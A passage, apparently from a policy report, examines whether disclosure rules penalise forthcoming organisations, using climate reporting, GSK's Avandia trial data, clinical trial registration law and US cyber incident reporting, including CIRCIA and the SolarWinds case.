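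The Pathways Alliance, a group of six large oil sands companies promoting a carbon capture project, promptly removed the content of its website. Member companies also took down or qualified environmental material on their own sites. They blamed uncertainty about what the law required, and nobody yet knew which methodologies would meet the requirements.

The amendments did give companies a reason to say less about climate, because a company had to be able to prove any climate claim it made. But much of what companies removed was promotional, and losing an advertisement is less serious than losing a safety report. Large industrial facilities in Canada still had to report their emissions to the federal government. Wiping an entire website was also a good way to protest against the law, so we can't infer from it how much the companies needed to remove.

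In its November 2025 budget, the government said the provisions were creating investment uncertainty and leading some parties to slow or reverse environmental efforts. That month it introduced a bill that would drop the methodology requirement and end private parties' access to the Tribunal for these claims, though companies would still need adequate and proper substantiation.

### Are companies saying less about climate?

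People in the field call this kind of silence "greenhushing", and the evidence for a general retreat is mixed. Early in the 2025 reporting cycle, a CDP spokesperson saw signs of more engagement than the year before, according to Eco-Business' *CDP sees 'greater than ever' uptake of disclosures despite ESG backlash* (2025). But the final count was around 22,100 companies, down 3% from 22,777 the year before, according to ESG Today's *CDP Reports 70% Jump in Companies Awarded Top Sustainability Reporting Scores* (2025).

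The decline may have sped up since. CDP scored nearly 20,000 companies in 2025, but Steelcase (2026), a furniture maker's announcement of its first A, puts the 2026 figure at more than 17,000. That is a considerable drop, though CDP doesn't score every response, and companies that miss the deadline can go unscored. CDP's investor audience also shrank, from 640 investors with $127 trillion in assets in 2025 to a little over 540 with $110 trillion in 2026.

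Large American companies haven't obviously stopped reporting. In 2025, 75% of the S&P 500 disclosed through CDP, compared with 68% that answered its survey in 2011. These totals don't cover advertisements, speeches and annual reports, where Canada's oil sands companies cut back. A company can keep sending emissions data to its investors after it stops talking about climate goals in public.

American companies have a political reason to do so. In July 2025, Florida's attorney general subpoenaed CDP and the Science Based Targets initiative, a nonprofit that checks corporate climate targets. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Climate Cartel* describes an inquiry into whether the two groups forced companies to reveal confidential business data and charged them for taking part, in breach of state antitrust or consumer protection laws. The following month,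 attorneys general from 23 Republican-led states wrote to the Science Based Targets initiative.

Under this theory, the companies that disclosed are victims, so the immediate burden falls on the organizations that collect the information, though that may change. Trellis' *Florida attorney general subpoenas CDP and SBTi* (2025) reported that the investigation could be used to target for-profit companies, and a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *The Climate Cartel* (2025), warned that state enforcement was likely to affect companies that adopt climate targets.

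Florida is also examining whether CDP's pressure on companies that don't participate had anti-competitive effects, according to The Capitolist. Much of the disadvantage of not disclosing comes from that pressure. If the state stopped it, companies would have less to lose by staying silent, even if none had been punished for disclosing. Florida has continued its campaign, subpoenaing another nonprofit in April 2026, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Environmental Law Institute*, though a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

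### Did mandates change who pays?

Britain's voluntary carbon disclosure regime penalized the most forthcoming companies. Until a 2013 rule required listed companies to publish their emissions, the heaviest emitters could avoid the market's reaction by not publishing. Investors required lower returns from most of the other companies that started publishing because of the rule.

The United States has no comparable national result. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 that would have made many large public companies report material emissions. It suspended the rule a month later, after opponents sued, and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it in court. Federal policy therefore left the burden of disclosure on the companies that chose to disclose.

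California went further with a 2023 law that requires companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions, whether or not they are publicly traded. The state's Air Resources Board set August 10, 2026 as the deadline for the first reports, which cover scopes 1 and 2. Scope 3 reporting begins in 2027, with some protection for estimates that companies make reasonably and in good faith.

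For the first round, the Board said in December 2024 that it would not penalize incomplete reports from companies that made a good-faith effort, and that it didn't expect figures from companies that weren't already collecting the data. This leniency is sensible for a new program, but it left the companies already measuring their emissions with the most to report, much as when reporting was voluntary. The burden should spread to the others as the leniency ends.

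Emissions figures are also easier to mandate than risk reports. A companion California law requires companies to publish their climate-related financial risks, which is closer to what ExxonMobil's shareholders had asked for. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked that law, but not the emissions law, while it considered a free speech challenge from business groups.

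## Clinical trial registration and the Avandia case

A company that publishes its drug trials discloses more than the few figures investors get from an emissions report. Outside scientists can analyze the trial data themselves and may find a danger the company never announced. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug maker, began posting its trial results in 2004 under legal pressure. Three years later, two researchers used those results to link Avandia, one of its best-selling drugs, to heart attacks.

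### What registration and results posting involve

To register a clinical trial, its sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge) adds an entry to a public database before enrolling the first patient. The entry describes the treatment, what it will be compared with, who can take part and how many participants the sponsor wants. According to *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*, it must also define the primary outcome, the main measure by which researchers will judge the treatment. Sponsors post results later. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, they do this by filling in tables on enrollment, participants' characteristics, outcomes and adverse events.

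Treatments tend to look better in medical journals than they are, and registration and results posting are both remedies for this. One cause is publication bias, where whole trials go unpublished because they failed. If 40 trials test a useless drug, about one will show a statistically significant benefit by luck, and doctors who read only about that one will think the drug works. Registration lets them see that the other 39 took place, and results posting lets them see how those trials turned out.

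The other cause is selective reporting within a trial. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The researchers can then present that outcome as the study's main one, unless they have already registered a different one. They can also report results only up to a favorable date. *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases*, by Damle, Lurie and Wolfe, describes a 2001 journal article that reported fewer ulcers after six months on the painkiller Celebrex. The researchers already had twelve months of data, which showed no such advantage, but didn't mention them.

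### The Paxil lawsuit and GSK's register

On June 2, 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, accusing it of suppressing data from at least four trials of its antidepressant Paxil. According to the suit, trials had shown that Paxil worked no better than a placebo in children and adolescents, and that in some cases it might be more likely to cause suicidal thoughts. The evidence included a leaked internal memo. KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* noted that this was the first lawsuit to claim that suppressing negative trial results was illegal.

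GSK reacted quickly, posting the full results of its Paxil trials in children and adolescents on June 10 and announcing a public register for all its drugs on June 18, according to American Medical News (2004). On August 26 it settled for $2.5 million, calling the accusations unfounded and saying it wanted to avoid the cost of defending itself. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the disputed data through posters, letters to doctors and meetings.

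The settlement required GSK to keep the register it had promised. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results* reported that GSK had until the end of 2005 to post summaries of studies completed since December 27, 2000, and of any older ones likely to matter to a doctor's judgment. No other major drug maker had agreed to disclose all its studies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*, and the terms went further than the industry's trade association wanted.

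The register was only partly voluntary, since GSK announced it 16 days after being sued. But this makes the case more useful as a test, since GSK opened its records on every drug because of a dispute over an antidepressant, not because of what its diabetes trials contained.

### What outsiders found in the Avandia trials

GSK planned to start posting trial results online with 65 trials of Avandia (rosiglitazone), its drug for type 2 diabetes, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*. Avandia lowers blood sugar, but nobody had established its effect on the heart, which matters because heart disease kills many people with diabetes.

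Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, tried to answer this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials. They searched the published literature, the website of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and GSK's register. Of 116 potentially relevant studies, they kept the 42 that had lasted more than 24 weeks, had a randomized control group and reported heart attacks and deaths from cardiovascular causes. They combined the results using a fixed-effects model, which assumes that the drug has the same effect in every trial and gives more weight to trials with more information.

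| Outcome | Odds ratio, Avandia vs. control | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 | 0.03 |
| Death from cardiovascular causes | 1.64 | 0.98 to 2.74 | 0.06 |

The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on Avandia, but the confidence interval only just excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no difference, and the interval for deaths includes 1. The absolute risk was also small. NEJM Clinician gives a baseline heart attack rate of 0.6%, which an odds ratio of 1.43 would raise to about 0.86%, or roughly 26 extra heart attacks for every 10,000 patients. That is far too few to notice in a trial with a few hundred participants, so Nissen and Wolski could hardly have found the increase without access to many small trials at once.

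The same month, the FDA advised patients taking Avandia to talk to their doctors about a potentially significant increase in risk. Annual sales fell from about $3 billion in 2006 to about $1.2 billion in 2009. *Rosiglitazone Revisited* (Nissen and Wolski, 2010) updated the analysis with trials published up to February 2010, again drawing on GSK's register, and concluded that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. That September, the FDA limited Avandia largely to patients whose diabetes other drugs couldn't control, and European regulators suspended it.

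Independent experts later reexamined a large GSK trial designed to study heart risks and did not confirm a higher risk of heart attack than with the standard diabetes drugs. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 and the rest in 2015, by which time Avandia had lost most of its market.

### What openness and concealment cost GSK

In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion, the largest health care fraud settlement in US history at the time. Much of the settlement concerned the promotion of drugs other than Avandia, including Paxil for patients under 18. But GSK also admitted failing to give the FDA certain safety data on Avandia between 2001 and 2007. The Avandia part of the settlement was about $900 million, including $657 million for civil claims that the company had misrepresented the drug's safety.

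So GSK was withholding Avandia data from its regulator during some of the same years it was posting Avandia trials publicly. This makes it hard to call GSK either forthcoming or secretive, but it allows a rough comparison of costs. By 2009, Avandia was bringing in nearly $2 billion a year less than in 2006. Even one year of that shortfall was about twice the Avandia part of the federal settlement. Revenue isn't profit, but a pill is cheap to make once it has been developed. GSK also had to settle thousands of lawsuits from patients.

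Concealing the Paxil trials had cost GSK even less. It paid New York $2.5 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size. British prosecutors investigated whether GSK had been slow to tell the UK regulator about the drug's risks to under-18s, but brought no case because the laws in force at the time were too weak, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*.

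On money alone, then, openness looks more expensive than concealment. But only the sales that GSK would have kept by staying silent count as a disclosure penalty. Medical Xpress (2010) mentions a Senate committee report on internal analyses of the drug by the FDA and GSK, so the suspicion might have become public without the register. If that had taken another three years, the disclosure penalty would be roughly the sales GSK lost in those years, less any extra punishment it would have faced for hiding the problem.

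Whether the penalty was unfair depends on whether Avandia caused heart attacks. If it did, losing sales was the right outcome, and the register worked as intended. If it didn't, GSK lost a valuable drug because it had published data that supported a false alarm, and losses like that make a company's lawyers wary of publishing anything. Later evidence makes a false alarm more plausible than it seemed in 2010, though the small trials were never precise enough to settle the matter.

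### Did rivals escape?

Most of GSK's rivals were much harder to examine in this way. In July 2007, Damle and colleagues searched for trial databases, including on the websites of all 65 members of the American drug industry's trade association. They found 17 private databases of results, 15 of which covered only one company's trials. Only six gave outcomes in enough detail to calculate risk ratios, the kind of figure a meta-analysis needs. Five let companies wait for FDA approval before posting, so results for a drug that never reached the market might not appear.

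But Avandia's closest competitor, Actos (pioglitazone), a drug of the same class, was also scrutinized. A meta-analysis of Actos found a hazard ratio for heart attack of 0.81 (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.02), according to Managed Healthcare Executive. For death, heart attack and stroke combined, the ratio was 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94), a statistically significant reduction. Doctors who switched patients from Avandia to Actos had a reason unrelated to which company was more open.

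Companies without such a register could also suffer badly. Sim and Detmer (2005) note in *Beyond Trial Registration* that Merck and Pfizer were criticized for withholding results that showed heart risks from a class of painkillers. Merck withdrew one of these drugs, Vioxx, in 2004 and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits, more than GSK's entire federal settlement.

I suspect secrecy mainly kept people from discovering modest risks in rivals' drugs. A large danger in a widely used drug tends to come out through a big trial, a leak or a lawsuit. But a small increase in a rare event may go unnoticed unless someone can pool dozens of trials, and in 2007 outsiders could do this much more easily for GSK's drugs than for most other companies' drugs.

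### Registered trials can be counted as missing

Registering a trial can also make its sponsor look bad, because anyone can search the register for trials that ended long ago and have no results. Unregistered trials don't appear in that search.

Suppose two companies each run 20 trials. The first registers all 20 and posts results for 15. The second registers eight and posts results for seven. An auditor will find five trials with overdue results at the first company and one at the second, and will calculate reporting rates of 75% and 88%. In fact, the second company has withheld 13 results and the first only five. The more forthcoming company gets the worse score because it registered every trial, including those whose results it withheld.

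British universities show how large the distortion can be. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials that had passed a 13-month deadline by October 2020 without results in the registry. US law appeared to require results for only four of the trials that were due, though a court ruling that year probably increased this number. For nearly all the others, no American, European or British rule required the universities to post summary results in the registry. The universities can fairly be criticized for falling short of the World Health Organization's recommended practice, but a university that had registered none of these trials would have had a clean record on this measure.

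Sloppy record-keeping can have the same effect. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) measured compliance with the US law but left out trials whose entries were too incomplete or inconsistent to show whether results were due. This was a reasonable precaution against false accusations, and the paper notes that the law holds sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries. But it made sponsors who filled in every field easier to catch. Transparency scores for AI developers have a similar weakness, since scorers can check only the commitments and tests that a developer has made public.

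One remedy is to identify trials through the ethics committees that approve them and the funders that pay for them. Their files could provide a list that doesn't depend on the sponsor's candor. This is like the EPA inspecting factories whether or not they report.

### A results law without fines

Congress made posting results mandatory in 2007, four months after the Avandia analysis. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that sponsors of trials covered by the law must generally submit results within a year of the primary completion date, the day researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. This applies to good and bad results, whether or not the product goes on sale. A rule clarifying which trials were covered took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

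DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them, or 40.9%. Including late postings, 63.8% of the trials had results and 1,523 had none. The share reported on time stopped improving in July 2018.

After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that industry sponsors' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other nongovernment sponsors. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that much of the problem is a lack of staff and routine. However, once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which may mean that their missing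 results are more often deliberate.

The law allows fines of over $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019, but found no record of any fine. The agency told them it wanted to achieve voluntary compliance without legal action.

The FDA has become somewhat more active since then. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. None had led to a fine, Columbia Gorge News reported. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows that the formal notices went to five companies, a foundation and two doctors, and it lists no penalties. When a campaign group petitioned for tougher enforcement, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit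 to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The agency found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting rules had no results in the registry. That is lower than the 36.2% DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, though the two counts don't cover the same trials. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

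The Duchesnay case is a small example of a registrant supplying the evidence against itself. In a preliminary notice that March, the FDA told the company that it appeared to owe results for a trial of a morning sickness drug in pregnant adolescents. The agency based this on its own files and the registry. It could also see that Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's system as recently as June 2022 without completing the submission, and it told the company that this didn't count.

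The FDA can fairly easily spot a sponsor that stays silent, because the registry lists the date when results are due. But so far the FDA has only sent letters, and it can start daily fines only if the sponsor still hasn't corrected the violation 30 days after a formal notice. A company with embarrassing results therefore loses very little by waiting. Most sponsors report anyway, which suggests that habit, professional norms and the wish to obey the law have some influence. Even so, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results from studies linked to newly approved drugs took more than a year to appear, on average.

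### What changed when journals refused unregistered trials

Medical journals had more success with a simpler threat. In September 2004, a committee representing the editors of 11 leading journals announced that the journals would no longer publish unregistered trials. From July 1, 2005, sponsors had to register new trials before enrolling patients, and they had until September 13 to register trials already under way.

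A 1997 US law already required trials for serious or life-threatening diseases to be registered, but companies often ignored it. In mid-2004 they had registered only 66% of the trials they were supposed to, compared with 95% for the National Institutes of Health, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, writes that companies and researchers at first resisted the editors' demand because they feared it would be burdensome and stifle competition.

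They changed their minds as the deadline approached. ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials in May 2005. Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality* that registrations rose 73% by October, with the sharpest increase at universities, where careers depend on publication. By 2007 the registry had over 40,000 trials. Its director at the time, Deborah Zarin, said that experts had been calling for registries for years, but the surge in registrations began only with the editors' announcement.

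Some of the increase came from a backlog. Registrations at Japan's main registry had a similar peak in September 2005, then fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. ClinicalTrials.gov had also widened its scope to fit the journals' rule, so some of the newly registered trials had not been eligible before October 2004.

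Sponsors didn't always register in good faith, either. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) examined 2,670 studies that companies had registered over those months and found the primary outcome field blank in 24% of them. A company that leaves this field blank can still pick its best result afterward, so these entries did little to prevent selective reporting.

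### Fewer successes after registration

Researchers reported far fewer successes when they had to commit to an outcome. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 25 published from 2000 on had all been registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

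Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an existing treatment, a harder test than a placebo. Greater publication of failed trials didn't explain the change either, because nearly all of the institute's large trials were published anyway. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterward, nearly half the trials could have been reported as successes, close to the earlier rate.

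This doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. The sample is small, and every trial changed status on the same date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. For example, the institute became more involved in running its trials, and ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. Kaplan and Irvin say that they can't draw a causal conclusion and that their results may not apply to industry-sponsored trials. But the fall from 57% to 8% is very large, and registration probably explains a good part of it.

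### Why a rule for everyone helped

If so, a researcher who registered trials alone in the 1990s would have been at a disadvantage. A researcher who ran 25 trials and registered them all could have expected about two successes, while colleagues with equally good treatments and no registered outcomes would have reported about 14. Readers would have concluded that the honest researcher's treatments were worse. Once leading journals required registration for every trial they published, readers could compare results on equal terms, and a null result no longer made one sponsor look worse than rivals who had chosen their outcomes afterward.

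The same goes for the fear of helping competitors. A company that registers a trial shows rivals what it is working on, but if everyone registers, it learns roughly as much about them as they learn about it.

Timing also mattered, because sponsors had to register a trial before they knew its result. A company that wanted to publish its successes therefore had to register its failures too. In the disclosure models described earlier, firms see their news before deciding whether to stay silent, and the journals took that option away. Editors could enforce the rule without inspectors by asking for a registration number whenever an author submitted a paper.

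The rule had less influence on a company that didn't care about publishing a particular trial, and it didn't require companies to post results. GSK therefore remained unusually exposed on results until the 2007 law extended a similar duty to its competitors. As long as the FDA doesn't fine anyone, a company that posts bad results on time can still do worse than one that waits for a letter from the agency.

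## Reports of cyber incidents

The FDA can look up which companies owe it trial results, but nobody has a similar list of companies that have been hacked, because often only the victim and the hackers know about a break-in. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that hasn't been hacked from one that is keeping a hack quiet, which is roughly the situation in Dye's model.

American laws meant to get companies to report cyber incidents have very different consequences for those that do. Health privacy law makes large breaches public and triggers an investigation of whoever reported them. A newer law for critical infrastructure keeps reports confidential and largely stops regulators from using them for enforcement. Publicly traded companies have faced legal risk mostly over how they described an attack.

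### Health breaches: every large report starts an investigation

Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors must report breaches of patient data unless the data was properly encrypted or destroyed. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the organization has to tell the patients and the US Department of Health and Human Services within 60 days of discovering it. It must also alert the news media if more than 500 of the victims live in one state. The department lists all breaches affecting 500 or more people on a public website, and its Office for Civil Rights investigates each one.

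The number of large breaches has been fairly steady. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* gives 656 for 2020, 609 for 2021, 626 for 2022, 732 for 2023 and 663 for 2024. Very few led to a fine or a paid settlement. The 2022 enforcement figures below come from the New York State Dental Association's *OCR Issues Two Annual Reports on HIPAA Compliance and HIPAA Breaches* (2024).

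| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Large breaches reported | 626 | 663 |
| Investigations completed | 846 | 785 |
| Investigations that ended in a payment | 3 | 12 |
| Total paid | $2.4 million | $7.8 million |

The two years aren't perfectly comparable, because the 2022 count covers all of the office's compliance reviews, which can involve matters other than breaches. Many completed investigations also concerned breaches from earlier years. Still, the chance of having to pay was about 1.5% in 2024 and lower in 2022. The 2024 payments average about $10,000 per investigation across all 785 investigations.

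An investigation burdens an organization even if it doesn't lead to a fine. Investigators can interview staff, demand records and visit the site, and they look at the organization's general security as well as the breach. In 2024 they often found that an organization had introduced stronger login checks only after hackers got in with a stolen password. In about 80% of the reviews completed in 2022, the organization had to correct something or pay a penalty. So an organization that reports a breach can usually expect an investigation and a list of things to fix.

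Patients can't sue under the federal privacy law, but they do sue under state law, and their lawyers can use the public list to find potential cases. These lawsuits can cost far more than $10,000.

Whether this penalizes disclosure depends on what would have happened to an organization that kept quiet. The law leaves some room to do so, since the organization makes the first judgment about whether an incident counts as a breach and how many people it affected. The count matters because the Office for Civil Rights publicly lists only breaches that affect 500 or more people, and it investigates all of them. It received 74,299 reports of smaller breaches for 2024 and opened investigations into two.

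Organizations can be penalized for underreporting how many people a breach affected. Sentara Hospitals, which operates in Virginia and North Carolina, mailed information about 577 patients to the wrong addresses but reported that only eight people were affected. It argued that the other letters didn't count because they contained no diagnosis or treatment details. The office learned of the incident from a complaint and told Sentara that it had to report the rest, but Sentara refused. Sentara paid $2.175 million in 2019, more than three times the average payment in 2024, though the settlement also covered a missing contract with its parent company.

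An organization with good security has less to fear from reporting. Encrypting data properly removes the duty to report its loss, and since 2021 the office has had to consider an organization's established security practices when setting penalties. These rules reward good security before a breach, but they give a hospital with poor security little reason to be honest about one.

### CIRCIA separates the report from enforcement

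Congress took a different approach in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require many companies in sectors such as energy, finance and transport to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA's main job is helping organizations defend themselves, and it doesn't regulate most of the companies that will report to it.

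The law limits what anyone can do with a report:

- Federal, state and local authorities may not use information they obtained solely from a report to regulate the company, including through enforcement. An exception applies if a regulator lets companies use CISA reports to satisfy its own reporting rules.
- CISA can share reports within the federal government only for listed purposes, which PolicyRisk's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* summarizes as protecting computer systems, responding to serious threats and investigating certain crimes.
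- Members of the public can't obtain reports through freedom of information requests.
- Under the U.S. Code, nobody can sue a company for submitting a report that follows the rules. Reports, and drafts written solely to prepare them, can't serve as evidence in court.

These protections nearly remove the penalty for disclosure but leave the consequences of the incident in place. Suppose hackers shut down a pipeline and the operator reports it. A customer who ran out of fuel can still sue over the shutdown, because the lawsuit protection covers only claims based solely on the act of reporting. Neither the customer's lawyers nor a safety regulator can rely on the operator's report, but the lawyers can demand server logs and emails that would have existed without it, and the regulator can open an investigation after reading about the shutdown in the newspaper.

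A company that stays silent can lose these protections. If CISA has reason to think a company failed to report, it can first ask for information. Under the U.S. Code, the company's response is treated like an ordinary report, so a late reporter can still get the protections. The company has 72 hours to give an adequate answer, according to PolicyRisk's *Noncompliance with Required Reporting*. After that, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over the information. According to PolicyRisk, the director can pass subpoenaed information to the Attorney General or a regulator if it might justify enforcement or criminal charges.

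Under CIRCIA, regulators largely cannot use facts against a company that volunteers them, but they can if CISA has to compel the company to disclose them. EPA's Audit Policy is similar, except that it reduces the fine instead of restricting how the evidence is used. A weakness of CIRCIA is that CISA needs some reason to suspect an incident before it can ask about it. The law also sets no fine for failing to report. A company that is confident nobody will find out therefore risks little by staying silent, although ignoring a subpoena can lead to a court case and punishment for contempt.

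Nobody knows yet whether the bargain works, because the reporting duty hasn't started. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline for the final version. It held more meetings with industry in June 2026. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, took those meetings as a sign of what might change. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1. It was still under review on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and for now only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

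The draft isn't public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, lists the open issues, including which companies and incidents the rule will cover and how it will fit with other reporting rules. That fit matters because CIRCIA's protections can't keep an incident confidential if another rule requires the company to announce it. Since December 2023, for example, companies listed on US stock markets have had to tell investors about a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

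### When protection for sharing threat data lapsed

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that voluntarily share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government or each other. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) distinguishes this law from CIRCIA, which collects reports of past incidents.

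The 2015 law shields companies from liability when they share information in the approved way, including under antitrust law, which might otherwise make rivals wary of sharing. Companies must remove personal information first, and what they share is exempt from public disclosure laws. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege and that the law restricts how regulators can use the information. The U.S. Code bars federal agencies from using it for purposes the law doesn't list.

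Congress gave the law a ten-year life and then failed to renew it on time:

- September 30, 2025: the law expired. Companies kept their protection for information they had already shared, but new exchanges had none, according to Mayer Brown (2025).
- November 2025: Congress revived the law until January 30, 2026.
- January 30, 2026: it expired again.
- February 3, 2026: a spending bill renewed it until September 30, with effect back to the first expiry, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains.
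- September 2026: a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that some three dozen business groups urged Congress in November to renew the law for ten years. Both parties support a long renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants to add limits on government pressure over online speech.

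The legal consequences of sharing changed while the companies and the threats stayed much the same. If fear of liability were the main obstacle, sharing should have dropped sharply when the protection disappeared. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share. But Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more.

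This is one person's impression, and his members had already signed up to share. The first lapse lasted about six weeks and the second only a few days, so companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protection. Sharing the address of a malicious website also reveals little about a company's failings. A company might share one without legal protection and still refuse to explain how hackers got past its defenses.

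Short renewals can be a problem in themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that they make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law. A legal department planning a new sharing program has to consider the law that will apply in three years, so a law that expires every few months isn't much help.

### SolarWinds and the statement on its website

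The best-known American lawsuit over a company's account of its own cybersecurity arose from a hack of SolarWinds, a Texas software company. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, the company's program for managing computer networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. US officials said the hackers then went further into the systems of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

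SolarWinds learned of malicious code in its software from FireEye, a security firm, on December 12, 2020, and told investors on December 14. Its shares fell about 25% over the next two days. Most of the drop was presumably a reaction to the hack itself. SolarWinds could hardly have kept the hack secret, because FireEye and the government were also warning the public.

FireEye had found the code while investigating a break-in at its own company, which it had announced on December 8. Its shares fell by about 13% the next day but were well above their old price before the end of the month. By then, investors had learned that FireEye was one of many victims and the one that caught the hackers. This example is encouraging for companies considering disclosure, but FireEye sold investigations of hacks, and few other victims could expect a hack to increase demand for their products.

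In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It made four main kinds of allegation:

- A security statement on the company's website claimed strong password rules and tight control over who could access its systems, while internal documents described serious weaknesses.
- The company's warnings to investors presented hacking as a general risk and left out the specific problems it knew about.
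- The announcement of December 14 played down the hack by not mentioning that attackers had already used the code against customers.
- The company's internal controls were inadequate.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He let the fraud claim over the website statement proceed because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was false, particularly about passwords and access. He rejected claims over more general boasts in blog posts and press releases. He also ruled that the SEC couldn't treat poor cybersecurity as a failure of internal accounting controls, which concern proper financial record-keeping.

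The judge's ruling on the December 14 announcement matters most to companies deciding how quickly to disclose an attack. SolarWinds wrote the announcement within two days, while still working out what had happened. The judge found that it conveyed how serious the hack was, and he faulted the SEC for relying on hindsight. If he had ruled the other way, a company in the middle of an attack would have had good reason to say as little as possible until it finished investigating.

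On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped what remained of the case. SolarWinds and Brown paid the agency nothing, and the dismissal prevents it from bringing the same claims again. The SEC said its decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds had separately agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

SolarWinds was in one sense penalized for disclosing, because no law required the website statement, and a company without one wouldn't have faced the claim that survived. But the SEC alleged that the statement made the company's security look better than it was, and a candid statement would have given the SEC much less basis for a claim. The case therefore shows the risk of publishing flattering claims or half-truths more than the risk of admitting problems.

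The lawsuit may have done more damage to candor inside companies. Much of the SEC's evidence consisted of presentations and messages in which SolarWinds staff criticized the company's security. Security executives told the court that using such material as evidence would discourage people in their position from writing problems down. That fear seems reasonable, because an engineer who puts a weakness in writing helps the company fix it but also creates a record that could appear in a complaint against the company and its security chief.

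### Four companies that played down the same hack

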